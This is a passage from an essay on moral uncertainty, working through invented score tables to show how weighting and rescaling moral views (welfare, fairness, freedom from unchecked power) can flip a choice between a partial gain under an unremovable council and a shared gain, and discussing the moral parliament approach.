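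The tests are also a poor fit when only some people gain, because they concern a single level of ability that changes for everyone. The bus driver may have no objection to people's abilities rising, except that two hundred thousand people have gained and she has not. Applied to that gap, the test is whether she would also object to making it smaller. She wouldn't, so she passes, and calling her biased would not address her complaint.

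### Weighing several moral views

Even an unbiased person may be unsure whether welfare, fairness or freedom from unchecked power matters most. One response is to weight each moral view by how likely it is to be right, score the options under each view, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for views whose scores can be compared.

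Suppose the country has to choose between a partial gain under a council that nobody can remove and a smaller gain that everyone shares. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Criterion | Partial gain | Shared gain | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 90 | 50 | 40% | 30% |
| Worst-off person | 50 | 60 | 20% | 20% |
| Freedom from unchecked power | 10 | 80 | 20% | 30% |
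| Share of potential value | 60 | 40 | 20% | 20% |

With the first weights, the partial gain scores higher, 60 to 56. The second weights move ten percentage points from average welfare to freedom, and the shared gain then scores higher, 59 to 52. Moving four points would have been enough to reverse the ranking. Few people know how confident they are in a moral view to within four points, so the ranking is too sensitive to the weights to act on.

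The scale used to measure welfare under each view can matter as much as the weights. In the four-world table, moving from A to C raises average welfare by 40.5 units but lowers the welfare of the worst-off person by 5. Suppose the country can choose only between A and C, and someone gives average welfare a weight of 30 percent and the worst-off person 70 percent. If a unit counts the same under both views, C ranks higher, because the weighted gain is about 12 (30 percent of 40.5) and the weighted loss is only 3.5 (70 percent of 5).

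But the two views may not share a unit, since one is about everyone and the other is about the worst off. A common solution is to rescale each view's scores so that its worst world gets 0 and its best gets 100. The result then depends on which worlds set the ends of the scale.

| Worlds that set the scale | C's lead on average welfare | A's lead on the worst-off person | Winner with 30/70 weights |
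|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 82 | 11 | C, by 25 to 8 |
| A, B and C | 82 | 50 | A, by 35 to 25 |
| A and C | 100 | 100 | A, by 70 to 30 |

The winner changes because D, which the country can't choose anyway, no longer sets the top of one scale. The weights and the lives of the people in A and C stay the same. More sophisticated ways of setting a scale, such as equalising how widely each view's scores vary, also depend on which options are compared.

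Without such an adjustment, a view with very high stakes can outweigh all the others. If settling the stars would be worth 10 million units on the total view, a policy that raises its chance by one percentage point is worth 100,000. Someone only 5 percent confident in the total view would still count that as 5,000 units, as much as the combined welfare of everyone in A. On this reasoning, the bus driver's interests would hardly ever affect a decision, even for someone who thought the total view almost certainly wrong.

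Bostrom and Ord also developed another approach, the moral parliament. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its weight, and the delegates bargain instead of adding up scores. This makes it harder for one view to win just because it implies enormous stakes, though the outcome still depends on the voting rules and on who sets the agenda.

Bargaining also encourages the delegates to look for better options. Those who care most about average welfare might let a court overrule the council, since they would give up little by doing so. If that raised the partial gain's score for freedom from 10 to 60 and left its other scores unchanged, the partial gain would beat the shared gain by 70 to 56 with the first weights and by 67 to 59 with the second.
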